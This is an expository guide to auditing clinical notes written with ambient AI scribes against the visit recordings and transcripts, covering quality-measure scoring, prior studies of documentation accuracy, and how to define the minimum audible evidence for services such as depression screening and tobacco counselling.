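# Auditing documented care against ambient encounter recordings and transcripts

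## Ambient scribes, quality measures and the question an audit asks

An ambient scribe is software that records a clinical visit, transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. Clinics adopt scribes to reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation. The recording also lets someone who was not in the room check whether the care described in the note took place. A reviewer who has only the chart can judge whether the note is complete and supports the bill, but cannot check it against what happened during the visit.

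An audit against recordings checks whether each documented service happened. A documented service is a statement in the signed note that a particular counselling, screening or assessment took place, such as "counselled on quitting smoking" or "depression screen negative". In the United States, these statements contribute to the scores that public and private payers use to judge clinicians and health plans.

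### One visit, from sound to code

Suppose a patient who smokes comes in about a painful knee. The clinician asks for her consent and starts recording. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes a deployment in which clinicians pressed a button in their health record's phone app to start recording, stopped at the end of the visit, and usually had draft sections to review in under a minute.

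Several programs run in that minute, and Kuhn (2026) points out in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that each works only from the output of the one before. The microphone captures only sound, so the system misses nods and any examination findings that the clinician sees but does not say aloud. Speech recognition then converts the sound to text by choosing words that fit both the signal and the statistics of earlier speech, and it can get them badly wrong. In the Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic of *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a scribe turned the drug name nebivolol into a phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". Further software produces the transcript by grouping the speech by voice and labelling each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. A wrong label leaves the words intact but changes who appears to have said them, so a clinician's question can end up as the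 patient's own statement.

A language model drafts the note from the transcript, following formatting instructions. Developers optimise such models for plausible, coherent text, and Kuhn warns that a draft may therefore read smoothly even where it is wrong. The clinician edits the draft, sometimes heavily. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and counted 1,804 word-level changes, 556 of them insertions. The clinician then signs the note, and the clinic reports parts of the visit as codes on an insurance claim or as structured data.

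Health systems keep the signed note and the coded data, but they and their vendors commonly delete the recording and transcript within weeks or months, and some scribes never store audio at all. It is less clear whether drafts are kept. The Irvine researchers could still retrieve theirs for a period of more than ten months, and Kuhn notes that vendors or health systems may hold drafts, transcripts and audio outside the clinical record. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* covers a case in which a clinic argued that its recordings served only administrative purposes and were not part of the record that patients may obtain.

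The audit tests the signed note because the clinician vouches for that version and the codes are based on it. Auditors check the note against the recording. The transcript makes the recording searchable, and the draft helps show where a false sentence was introduced.

### How documentation earns quality credit

A quality measure scores a provider by the share of eligible patients whose records show a given service. Two current examples are part of the Merit-based Incentive Payment System. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs Medicare, uses this system to adjust clinicians' Medicare payments according to their scores.

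CMS itself owns the depression measure. Under the 2026 claims specification, CMS's *Preventive Care and Screening: Screening for Depression and Follow-Up Plan*, a patient aged 12 or over counts as a success if she completed a standardised screening questionnaire on the day of the visit or in the 14 days before it and, where the result was positive, the clinician documented a follow-up plan on the day of the visit. A referral, a prescription or another treatment qualifies as a plan; a second questionnaire does not. The record must name the questionnaire, for instance the PHQ-9, a nine-item form. It need not give the score, only whether the result was positive or negative. The clinician then puts a code on the claim: G8510 for a documented negative screen, G8431 for a documented positive screen with a documented plan. (The electronic version of the measure, on the eCQI Resource Center's *Preventive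 Care and Screening* page, allows two more days for the plan.)

The score is a simple fraction. A worked example in the eCQI Resource Center's *2026 eCQM Flow* (2025) starts with 100 patients and removes 20 whom the measure excludes (those who have ever had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder) and 20 with an accepted reason for not screening, such as refusal. Of the remaining 60, 40 have the screening on record:

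40 / (100 − 20 − 20) = 67%

According to the eCQI Resource Center's *Preventive Care and Screening* pages, the tobacco measure belongs to the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a private body that writes measures for health plans. CMS publishes the claims version, *Preventive Care and Screening: Tobacco Use: Screening and Cessation Intervention*, which sets out three rates: the share of patients screened for tobacco use, the share of identified users who received help to quit, and a combination of the two. Only the rate for identified users counts towards performance in the payment system. Help to quit means medication or counselling, and counselling of three minutes or less is enough, but handing over a brochure doesn't count. For the patient with the painful knee, the clinician would submit G9902 (screened, tobacco user) and G9906 (received an intervention). If the clinic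 submits the measure more than once in the year, CMS uses the most advantageous code.

Both specifications require the service to take place. CMS describes screening as the completion of a tool, so a clinician who documents a questionnaire that nobody filled in has not met the measure. But the measure is calculated from codes, which are based on the record, and no step checks the record against the visit. A note with the words "PHQ-9 negative" supports G8510 equally well whether the patient answered nine questions or none. The code for failure, G8432, also depends on the record. It stands for "Depression screening not documented, reason not given", so it covers both a screening that the clinician skipped and one that the clinician carried out but forgot to write down.

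If 6 of the 40 screenings in the worked example never took place, the true rate is 34 of 60, or 57%, while the reported rate stays at 67%. A few sentences can also decide whether a provider reaches a target. Oregon uses this measure as an incentive for the organisations that run its Medicaid care, and Oregon Health Authority's *Screening for Depression and Follow-Up Plan* (2025) sets the 2026 benchmark at 77.1%. An organisation with 40 successes among 60 patients would need 47 to meet the benchmark, so seven more notes with the right words would be enough.

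NCQA has moved a related measure further in this direction. Health plans used to report on smoking-cessation advice through a patient survey. Kolinski (2025), in *Tobacco Cessation HEDIS Measure Planned for MY 2026*, announced a replacement that draws on electronic clinical data. In it, an NCQA analyst argued that results would be more accurate and that billing gives clinicians a reason to document accurately. Billing certainly gives them a reason to document, but it is less clear that it makes the documentation accurate. Although the survey relied on patients' imperfect memories, it did not depend on what clinicians wrote.

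### Done, documented, or only one of the two

A service either took place or did not, and the signed note either has it or does not.

| | Documented | Not documented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Done** | Care took place and earns credit | *Done, not documented*: care took place and earns no credit |
| **Not done** | *Documented, not done*: credit without care | No care and no credit |

Scribes can cause "done, not documented" errors, in which the note omits care that the clinician provided. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Participants reported that drafts left out negative screening histories and were inconsistent in capturing the assessments of Medicare's annual wellness visit. A clinician who does not correct such a draft loses credit for work she did.

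The two errors shift a score in opposite directions, so a provider with equal numbers of each would report the correct rate even though the underlying records were wrong. An omission may lead to a patient repeating a questionnaire, but a false "negative" can leave her unscreened, because CMS asks for depression screening once per measurement period and a clinician who sees it on record has little reason to screen again.

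This audit mainly looks for care that was "documented, not done". It starts from statements in signed notes and checks the recording for the matching event, so it cannot find services that were provided but left out of the notes. To count those omissions, an auditor would have to listen to the visits first and then search the notes.

### Where a false statement comes from

Sometimes the scribe generated the unsupported statement. The cardiologists in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* caught a draft that included "Advice: continue chemotherapy" when the patient had only described their cancer history. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that scribes had recorded history as physical examination in telephone consultations, and had recorded a treatment as delivered after the clinician explicitly retracted it.

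Templates and copied text can put the same kind of sentence into a note even when no scribe is used. Compliance guidance in UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe* likens the risks of scribes to the older risks of copy-forward (carrying text over from an earlier visit), templates and cloned notes. A template for a routine check-up may contain "tobacco cessation counselling provided" by default, and the sentence stays unless the clinician deletes it.

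The clinician may also have added the statement. Clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues described adding time spent, counselling, options discussed and screening details to drafts that lacked them, partly to meet billing requirements. One said that more detail in the note meant "the more coding and billing we can do". These clinicians were describing how they fixed omissions, and their additions may all have been true. An insertion therefore shows who supplied the sentence but not whether it is true, and the financial motive is still a reason to check.

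An auditor can largely tell these sources apart by comparing the transcript, the scribe's draft and the signed note. Suppose the signed note for the knee patient contains "counselled on cessation", but the transcript has no such advice. If the sentence is in the draft, the scribe produced it and the clinician left it in. If it is not, it was added between drafting and signing, by template, by copying or by hand. The patient's earlier notes and the clinician's notes on other patients can help narrow this down. Wording that recurs across notes suggests a template or copying, while wording found nowhere else suggests typing. The test is imperfect because some clinicians type the same phrase every time and some scribes have templates of their own, especially for the examination.

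An auditor who has only two of the three versions lacks information she needs. With the transcript and the signed note, she can see that a statement lacks support but not how it got into the note. With the draft and the signed note, she can see the edit but not whether it was right. Guo and colleagues, for example, compared 200 edited notes but had no audio, so they could not determine why clinicians made each edit or verify that it was correct.

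The transcript can also be wrong. If the transcript and the draft agree but the recording differs from both, the error came from speech recognition or speaker labelling, so the scribe is still its source.

A false statement counts as false wherever it came from, though its origin bears on who should fix it. UTHealth Houston's guidance includes a typical attestation for the clinician to sign, which begins "I personally performed the services described". Its follow-up article, *Ambient Documentation*, treats unreviewed notes that describe examinations that never took place as a significant risk for coding and billing, even though the scribe wrote them.

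### The four verdicts

For each documented service the audit reaches one of four verdicts. The examples are invented.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | The recording contains the service | The note has "counselled on quitting smoking". The clinician advises the patient to stop and offers nicotine patches. |
| Contradicted | The recording contains something that conflicts with the statement | The note has "PHQ-9 completed today, negative". The clinician tells the patient that they will leave the questionnaire for next time, and they do. |
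| No support found | The recording should contain the service and does not | The note has "counselled on quitting smoking". The recording is clear and complete; the patient mentions that she smokes, and the talk goes straight back to her knee. |
| Cannot be settled | The service could have taken place without a trace on the recording, or the recording is too poor or incomplete to decide | The note has "PHQ-9 negative". Nobody mentions the form, but the patient may have filled it in before the visit. |

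"Unsupported" covers two of these verdicts together: contradicted, and no support found.

If the recording contains neither the smoking advice nor the questionnaire, an auditor should judge the two differently. Counselling is spoken, so a complete recording of the visit should include any that took place. But a patient can complete a PHQ-9 silently on paper, and CMS accepts one from up to 14 days earlier, when no scribe was running. An auditor who marked the documented PHQ-9 as unsupported would be faulting the clinician for something the microphone could not pick up.

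## What past comparisons of notes with recordings found

Researchers were comparing clinical notes with the visits they describe long before ambient scribes existed. Their findings give auditors a rough idea of how many documented services fail this check in notes written without AI. The results vary widely, partly because clinicians write notes differently and partly because the researchers counted different things.

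These researchers put an observer in the room, recorded the visit, or sent in a trained actor posing as a patient to find out what happened in a visit. Oxford University Press (2016) likens the actor to a mystery shopper who knows what to look for in a clinic. The actor tells a story that should prompt certain questions and tests, then reports what the clinician did. Because every clinician hears the same script, the researchers know beforehand what care the visit calls for and can compare clinicians.

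### Counselling that never reached the record

In *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009) searched the literature up to August 2004 and reviewed 15 reports from 11 studies. Each report compared an indirect measure of what clinicians do (the medical record, the patient's account or the clinician's own account) with an observer's account, a recording or the report of an actor playing a patient. For the medical record, sensitivity is the share of visits with a given service where the record documents it, and specificity is the share of visits without that service where the record omits it.

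One study in the review comes close to an audit against recordings. In *Comparison of patient questionnaire, medical record, and audio tape*, Wilson and McDonald (1994) used data from a controlled trial in British general practice to compare doctors' records with audio tapes of 516 consultations. The consultations were with 16 doctors in ten Nottinghamshire practices.

| Service | Sensitivity of the record | Specificity of the record |
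| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking advice | 31% | 99% |
| Alcohol counselling | 29% | 100% |
| Blood pressure measurement | 83% | 93% |

Doctors at the time often left counselling out of their notes but hardly ever recorded advice that wasn't on the tape. When they advised a patient about smoking, they wrote it down less than a third of the time, and they recorded advice about alcohol no more often.

American studies in the same review had similar results. Stange and colleagues (1998) placed observers in more than 4,400 visits to family doctors in Ohio. The records included 92% of the laboratory tests that the observers noted but only 8% of the dietary advice, and specificity for counselling was again close to 100%. Another team sent actors on 160 visits to 20 primary care doctors and scored seven items of preventive care, including tobacco screening, advice to quit and alcohol screening. The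 doctors delivered 61.7% of the care that was due according to the actors but 45.8% according to the charts, so a quality measure calculated from the charts would have understated their preventive care by 16 points.

Patients, unlike records, tended to overstate the care they had received. In Wilson and McDonald's study, questionnaires picked up 74% of the smoking advice on the tapes, more than twice as much as the records did, but only about half of the patients who reported advice had received any. If records are still like those of 1994, NCQA's move from a patient survey to clinical data for its smoking measure will produce fewer false reports of advice but more omissions.

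An auditor should not take a specificity of 99% to mean that 99% of documented services took place. Specificity is a share of the visits *without* the service, whereas an audit starts from the notes that have it. The share of those notes that is false also depends on how common the service is:

false share = false entries / (false entries + true entries)

Suppose that doctors give smoking advice in 300 of 1,000 visits and keep records as they did in 1994. They record the advice in 93 of those 300 visits (31%) and falsely record it in 7 of the other 700 (1%), so 7% of the entries are false. If they give advice in only 70 of the 1,000 visits and record it at the same rates, they make 22 true entries and 9 false ones, so 29% are false. An audit will therefore find a larger share of unsupported entries for a service that clinicians seldom deliver, even if they document it as carefully as any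 other.

Hrisos and colleagues could calculate this share for a few studies. In the 160 actor visits, 85% of the chart entries for care that the case required were true, and the other 15% described care that had not taken place. This is the review's closest figure to what an audit measures, but it combines history-taking, examinations, tests and treatment, so we can learn little from it about counselling alone.

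### Care in the note that did not take place

The older results may no longer hold, because clinicians now write notes differently. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) note in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* that CMS began tying payment to documentation in 1995 and that electronic records have since made automatically filled text common in notes. Studies from this later period found many entries without matching care.

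For *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020), eight actors playing four patient cases carried hidden recorders into visits with 36 physicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. The researchers compared 105 notes with the audio and identified 455 findings that the physicians had not charted and 181 charted findings that they never made, an average of 1.7 false findings per note. Nine notes in ten had at least one error.

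The false entries also affected billing. US clinicians bill an office visit at a numbered level, and a higher level pays more. In 21 cases the note justified a higher level than the audio did, and in 4 cases a lower one, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce (P = .005). Forty notes reached level 4, but the audio justified that level for only 23 visits, so the notes inflated the number of level 4 visits by 74%. The imbalance doesn't show that anyone meant to overcharge, because a template that fills in a complete examination raises the level whatever the physician intends.

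New CMS documentation requirements for office visits took effect in 2021, so the billing result may not apply to current notes. Weiner, Wang and colleagues warn against generalising their error rates, which come from a small group of physicians in one health system.

Berdahl and colleagues studied two emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. Trained observers, most of them undergraduates, followed nine licensed doctors in specialist training through 180 visits, with two audio recorders in the room. To keep the doctors behaving normally, the researchers told them the study was about how they used their time. Twelve doctors originally took part, but three withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose.

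The researchers checked two sections of each note, the review of systems and the physical examination. The review of systems is a set of questions about symptoms in each body system (heart, lungs, skin and so on). The median note listed 14 systems, while the median recording included discussion of 5. Using the recordings, the researchers confirmed 755 of the 1,961 documented systems (38.5%). For the physical examination, they excluded statements that no observer could check, such as "respirations unlabored", and confirmed 760 of the 1,429 systems documented as examined (53.2%).

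The 38.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads a single stock phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, and the researchers counted this as a statement that the doctor had covered all 14 systems. When they ignored the phrase, the confirmed share rose to 54.2% (707 of 1,304). If a symptom could belong to several systems, they favoured the doctor by assigning it in whichever way gave more systems discussed and fewer documented. However, a student observer could miss a manoeuvre that another doctor would have noticed, and observers were not present for every contact with a patient.

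Most of the unsupported examinations were of body regions that had little to do with the complaint. The table shows how many of the documented examinations lacked support, by reason for visit.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
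| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When a patient had abdominal pain, the doctors nearly always examined the abdomen if they documented doing so. They usually had not examined the ears, nose and throat, even when they recorded a normal result. This would be consistent with a template supplying a full normal examination and the doctor changing only the relevant part, although the study could not test the effect of templates. A template's default sentence about smoking advice may similarly remain in the note of a patient who came about her knee, but these data are about examinations and cannot confirm that the same happens with counselling.

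A later VA study by a different Weiner, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024), recorded 49 visits by real patients to 11 clinicians at five primary care clinics. None of the clinicians used a scribe, but their record system offered templates. Two reviewers independently compared each note with a transcript, and a third settled disagreements about which elements were present. Nearly half of the notes had information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not, which this audit would label "no support found". Fewer notes were accurate on matters the clinician had raised (21 of 49) than on matters the patient had raised (31 of 49).

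The same reviewers also rated the notes' general qualities from 1 to 5, giving averages of 4.0 for accuracy and 4.6 for internal consistency. Notes can evidently score well while containing statements that nobody can trace to the visit, so an auditor who wants to know about a particular service has to check that service rather than rely on an overall score.

### Omissions, and the person writing the note

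In the 2024 VA study, whether the note included a discussion depended partly on who had raised the issue. When the clinician raised a psychosocial issue, such as stress or trouble affording food, 92% of notes included what was said, compared with 45% when the patient raised it. For medical issues that patients raised, 31% of notes did.

On surgical ward rounds, a senior surgeon leads the discussion at the bedside and an intern writes it down, which is much the same job an ambient scribe does. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 of these encounters with 78 patients at two hospitals in South Australia. A senior clinician sorted the points discussed by importance, and other clinicians reviewed the sorting without seeing each other's answers. A point was "major" if leaving it out could seriously affect the patient's progress or delay discharge. The researchers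 then checked whether each point appeared in the note.

Of 1,230 major points, the interns recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and left out 28.3%. The abstract gives the omitted share as 32.4% because it includes the incorrect points. Some of the incorrect entries reversed what had been said. One patient told the team she still felt nauseous, but the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". In another case the surgeon wanted a urinary drain removed, but the intern wrote that it should stay in.

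The study started from the filmed conversation and checked the note against it, so it could detect a false entry only if the entry contradicted something on film. It would not have counted an examination that the intern made up and nobody had mentioned. The 4.1% is therefore a rate of contradictions. It does not cover entries with no counterpart in the discussion, which an audit that starts from the note would find.

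The share of major points that individual interns recorded correctly ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, and interns with more months of experience did no better. Berdahl and colleagues found that each doctor documented in much the same way at the two emergency departments where they all worked.

Notes were not clearly more accurate when a scribe helped write them. In the emergency departments, observation confirmed 36.7% of the review of systems and 53.6% of the examination when a human scribe assisted, against 40.1% and 52.8% without one. This is weak evidence that scribes make no difference, because nearly every visit at one hospital had a scribe and no visit at the other did, so the effect of scribes can't be separated from differences between the hospitals. The study was also too small to detect differences of this kind, and the doctors could edit what the scribe had written. It does suggest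 that having someone else prepare the text will not by itself improve accuracy if the doctor who signs it accepts the same stock phrases.

### Mismatches that came from the recording

Some apparent errors in these studies were not errors in the notes. In Wilson and McDonald's study, doctors took blood pressure without mentioning it aloud, so the record had a correct reading that the tape lacked. The 93% specificity for blood pressure therefore understates the records' accuracy.

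An early study of three paediatricians and 51 visits gives a more extreme case. Hrisos and colleagues calculated a specificity of only 9% for diagnoses, because the paediatricians often wrote down a diagnosis they had not said aloud. The tape was sound evidence of what the doctors told parents, but nearly useless for judging whether they had reached a diagnosis.

Even video can miss much of a consultation. One report in the review found that video recordings captured a median of 48%, with a range from 10% to 100% depending on the clinical action. An unsupported rate that an auditor takes from a study of examinations will therefore partly reflect these gaps, which affect spoken counselling less.

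Shared decision-making raises a different difficulty because it comes in degrees. A clinician may document, for example, that she and the patient jointly decided on screening for lung cancer, and that discussion should be audible on a recording. In *Communication patterns in decision-making consultations between patients with advanced cancer*, a researcher audio-recorded consultations with oncologists, and a colleague scored each for shared decision-making using the OPTION-12 rating instrument. Such a score measures how far patient and clinician shared the decision, while a note usually contains only a statement that they did. To compare the two, an auditor would first have to decide how high a score the statement requires, and a stricter cut-off would classify more of the same notes as false.

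### A baseline from before AI scribes

In an interview about the emergency department study, *How Often Does Doctor's Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*, one of the researchers suggested that an accurate audio transcript could be much more valuable to patients than the existing system. Ambient scribes now routinely produce such transcripts. People wrote the notes in all the studies above, with or without templates, so false entries were common before any language model drafted a note.

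Finding unsupported statements in scribe-assisted notes therefore doesn't show that the scribe caused them. Comparing the audit's results with those of the emergency department study or the 160 actor visits would not be a fair test, since the studies differ in setting, period and the care they checked. Suppose a clinic adopts a scribe and finds that 20% of its documented examinations lack support. The scribe would seem to have made notes more accurate when compared with the emergency department study, where 47% of the checkable examinations went unconfirmed, but less accurate when compared with the actor visits, where 15% of the chart entries for required care were false.

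Taking an average would not solve the problem. The figures for false content do not even share a denominator:

| Study | Figure for false or unsupported content | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson and McDonald | 1% | Visits without smoking advice on tape whose record had it |
| Weiner, Wang and colleagues | 1.7 | False findings per note |
| Berdahl and colleagues | 47% | Checkable examination entries that observers did not confirm |
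| Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues | Nearly half | Notes with information that reviewers could not verify |
| Treloar and colleagues | 4.1% | Major points of discussion that the note got wrong |

The more statements a note contains, the more likely it is that at least one is unsupported, so the share of notes with an unsupported statement will usually be higher than the share of statements that are unsupported. Converting one figure into the other requires the number of statements in each note and some knowledge of how errors cluster. Even figures with the same denominator may rest on different evidence, since an actor playing the patient can see an examination that an audio recorder misses. Hrisos and colleagues chose not to combine the results in their review because the studies measured different behaviours by different methods.

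Another limitation is the small number of clinicians. Nine doctors from one training programme handled all 180 emergency visits, and 11 clinicians handled the 49 visits in the 2024 VA study. When clinicians differ as much as the ward-round interns did, a few unusual ones can change the result. In most of these studies the clinicians also knew they were being watched or recorded, and may have taken more care than usual. The hidden recorders used in 2020 avoided this problem, but they recorded only visits by scripted patients.

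A clinic that wants to know what its scribe has changed needs its own baseline, measured with the same rules for what counts as support. Ideally the baseline would cover the same clinicians, because clinicians' habits differ so much. A baseline is hard to get when the scribe also makes the recordings, because none exist from before it was introduced. One solution is to record a random share of visits with the patients' consent, withhold the scribe's draft, and have clinicians write those notes as they did before.

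## Turning a documented service into a question the recording can answer

UTHealth Houston's *Trust, But Verify!*, a guide to auditing scribe-written notes, includes the question "Does the note reflect the actual discussion?" The question is sensible but too broad to score consistently. Two reviewers could agree on every word of a recording and still answer differently because one expects a full summary and the other only the main points. An audit needs a narrower question for each documented service. The auditor should write these questions before listening to the recording, so that what she hears doesn't influence what she accepts.

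### Writing the question

The procedure has four steps.

1. Copy the sentence from the signed note word for word. If it reports several things, split it into separate statements.
2. List the acts that each statement implies.
3. Mark the acts that a complete recording of the visit would make audible.
4. Decide on the least that counts as support, and put it as a question with a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose the note says "Counselled on quitting smoking for 5 minutes, leaflet given". This implies that the clinician advised the patient to stop, that they talked for about five minutes, and that the patient received a leaflet. The advice would be audible and the transcript's timestamps would show how long the talk lasted, but handing over the leaflet might make no sound. To check the advice, an auditor could ask, "During this visit, does a clinician advise the patient to stop using tobacco, or discuss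 with her how to stop?"

The minimum should come from the note's wording when it is specific. "PHQ-9 score 4" names a questionnaire and a result, so the auditor looks for that questionnaire. "Screened for depression" does not specify a method, so the auditor has to take the minimum from the quality measure or billing code that the sentence supports. The auditor's own idea of good care is a poor substitute because the clinician could not have known it.

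### Text that no recording can check

Some sentences in a note don't imply that the doctor did anything. Berdahl and colleagues compared emergency doctors' notes with what observers saw, and called text verifiable if it implied an observable manoeuvre or an instruction to the patient. "Lungs clear to auscultation" is verifiable because the doctor must have used a stethoscope, but "Respirations unlabored" isn't, since anyone in the room could form that impression without doing anything.

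Of the 1,701 body systems that the doctors documented as examined, 272 (16%) had only non-verifiable text. The researchers excluded these and found that 53% of the rest were confirmed. The share would have been 45% if they had counted all 272 as unconfirmed, and 61% if they had counted them all as confirmed. An auditor should therefore set non-verifiable text aside before calculating the confirmed share, and report how much of it there was.

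Notes on counselling also contain both checkable and uncheckable statements. "Discussed the risks of smoking" and "patient verbalised understanding" can be checked against the recording because they imply that someone spoke. "Patient understands the risks" and "motivated to quit" describe a state of mind.

Berdahl and colleagues had observers in the room, so the text they could verify included silent manoeuvres. With audio alone, less of the text is verifiable. UTHealth Houston's guide gives the example of a draft that includes a normal heart examination when the clinician neither discussed nor performed one. A recording could establish that the clinician didn't discuss the examination, but silence would not prove that they didn't perform it.

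### Four services, four minimums

The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire asks how often, over the past two weeks, the patient has been bothered by nine problems: little interest in things, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and the scores are added up. If the clinician administers it aloud, the recording must contain all nine items, each with an answer that a reviewer could place on the scale. The clinician may paraphrase, and the patient may answer two items at once, but a single general question such as "How's your mood been?" does not count as administering the questionnaire.

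Often the clinician asks only the first two items, which make up the PHQ-2, a tool CMS also lists as acceptable. A commenter in *Clarifications / fixes to the CMS2v14 make CMS2v15 more problematic*, a thread on the eCQM Issue Tracker, the official site for questions about electronic measures, says it is normal in primary care to start with the PHQ-2 and go on to the PHQ-9 only if it is positive. Two questions can therefore be a proper negative screen. If the note says "PHQ-9 negative", it names the wrong tool, but the auditor should still log that a qualifying screen took place, because the clinic's score is right.

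After a positive screen, the follow-up plan is easier to check in a recording than the questionnaire. CMS allows the patient to complete the questionnaire before the visit but requires the clinician to discuss the plan with her during the visit, so a complete recording should include that discussion.

**Tobacco counselling.** Asking "Do you smoke?" is screening, which CMS counts separately from help to quit. The question and its answer support only "tobacco use assessed". Because even minimal advice meets the measure, one clear sentence such as "I'd urge you to stop" is enough for "counselled". A prescription for nicotine patches also meets the measure, but a prescription alone is not counselling. Advice about vaping counts too, since CMS treats e-cigarettes as tobacco.

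**Advance care planning.** CMS's *Advance Care Planning* (2025) defines this service as a voluntary, face-to-face discussion of the care the patient would want if she could no longer decide for herself. It includes an explanation of advance directives, the documents in which people record such wishes or appoint someone to decide for them. Filling in a form is optional. A reasonable minimum is that the clinician explains what a directive does and that the patient, or a relative speaking for her, talks about her wishes. Asking whether she has a living will and hearing "yes" does not meet that minimum.

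A documented fall-risk assessment needs very little evidence in the recording. For its measure of patients aged 65 and over, the eCQI Resource Center defines the screening as an assessment of whether the person has had a fall or has problems with gait or balance, and requires no particular tool. One question about falls, with an answer, supports "fall-risk screening done". If the note names a test, the recording should contain more. In the timed Get-Up-And-Go, someone times the patient as she stands up from a chair, walks a short distance, turns, comes back and sits down, so the recording should at least contain the instructions.

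### Checking minimum times

Some billing codes require a minimum length of conversation. The tobacco thresholds below come from the code descriptions reproduced in *Counseling to Prevent Tobacco Use*, a page from Noridian Medicare, a contractor that processes Medicare claims. The planning thresholds come from CMS.

| Code | Service | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99406 | Tobacco counselling, intermediate | More than 3 minutes, up to 10 |
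| 99407 | Tobacco counselling, intensive | More than 10 minutes |
| 99497 | Advance care planning, first 30 minutes | 16 to 45 minutes |
| 99497 and 99498 | Advance care planning, with one further unit | 46 to 75 minutes |

The planning code is for 30 minutes but can be billed from 16, because a provider may bill a unit of time once its midpoint has passed. The tobacco codes' descriptions include minimum times, so the auditor applies those as written.

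To measure the time, the auditor finds each stretch of talk on the topic, times it from the start of the first utterance to the end of the last, and adds the times together. Suppose a clinician discusses smoking from 04:10 to 05:25 and again from 11:40 to 12:50. That makes 75 + 70 = 145 seconds, or 2 minutes 25 seconds. The conversation satisfies the quality measure but doesn't justify 99406. If the note has "4 minutes", the auditor should mark the counselling as supported and the time as contradicted. But clinicians estimate times, so a discrepancy isn't worth recording as an error unless it crosses a threshold.

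CGS Medicare's *Counseling to Prevent Tobacco Use* (2016), a reminder from another contractor, says the note must show how long each counselling visit took. A clinician who counselled for seven minutes but left out the time has broken this billing rule without writing anything false.

Timestamps would have been useful in an audit of advance care planning in doctors' offices. *Medicare Providers Did Not Always Comply With Federal Requirements* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) reviewed the medical records behind 691 paid services and found that 466 did not comply. In 268 of those cases, the provider had documented the planning but had not separated its time from the rest of the visit. One note read "We have spent 35 minutes in obtaining interval history and performing clinical exam" and then added that the clinician had reviewed the patient's directives. The sample's failure rate is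 unusual because 554 of the 691 services went to just 25 patients, who had each received 15 or more. For all office claims in 2019, the auditors estimated that $42.3 million of $70.1 million, about 60%, went to services that did not comply. They could not tell from the records how many of the 268 conversations had lasted at least 16 minutes, which a reviewer with recordings could have measured.

Reviewers can find it hard to decide which parts of a conversation count as advance care planning. CMS excludes time spent actively managing the patient's other problems. In its example, a doctor adjusts the medicines of a woman with heart failure, diabetes and dementia. She then raises the possibility of a heart transplant, and goes on to discuss her wishes and complete a directive. Suppose the transplant discussion takes 4 minutes, and her wishes and the directive take 13. The planning lasted 13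 minutes if the transplant discussion is excluded and 17 if it is included, and the threshold lies between the two. Reviewers should calculate both totals. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice doesn't affect the result. Otherwise, the audit's rule for doubtful cases applies.

Some claims need no such work. If the complete recording of a visit lasts 12 minutes, the visit cannot contain 16 minutes of planning.

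### Declined, postponed, done earlier or withdrawn

Much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from services that someone mentioned but did not deliver during the visit. The table applies one set of rules to a note containing "Counselled on quitting smoking".

| What the recording contains | Verdict | Wording that would be supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinician asks if the patient would like to talk about quitting. She refuses, and they move on. | Contradicted | "Offered counselling, declined" |
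| The clinician advises her to quit and offers patches. She refuses the patches. | Supported | "Counselled, declined medication" |
| The clinician tells her that they will discuss smoking next time. | Contradicted | "To discuss at next visit" |
| The patient mentions that a pharmacist advised her last month. Nobody advises her today. | No support found | "Reports advice from pharmacist last month" |
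| The clinician begins, "About the smoking", then adds, "No, let's leave that today." | Contradicted | "Cessation not discussed today" |

A refusal affects the score as well as the note, because the depression measure leaves out patients who refuse the screening. If the note says "PHQ-9 negative" for a patient who refused, she is wrongly counted as a success instead of being left out. According to an eCQM Issue Tracker answer about an earlier version of the measure, this exception also covered patients who screened positive and then refused the follow-up plan. The auditor therefore has to establish what the patient refused, since someone who listens to advice but turns down the treatment has still received the advice.

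A promise to counsel the patient later does not support a note that counselling took place, but some documented services are themselves plans. "Referred to psychology" is supported if the clinician tells the patient during the visit that he will refer her, even though the appointment is weeks away.

A visit note can wrongly say that tobacco counselling took place at that visit even though the quality measure was met, because CMS lets another clinician provide the intervention and accepts one from the six months before the measurement period. The simplest rule is to read an undated sentence in a visit note as a claim about that visit, and to log any earlier care separately so that someone can check whether the measure was met. If the patient mentions that the nurse counselled her that morning, the verdict should be "cannot be settled" until the auditor has looked for the nurse's entry. The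 patient's word alone is weak evidence, as Wilson and McDonald's tapes showed.

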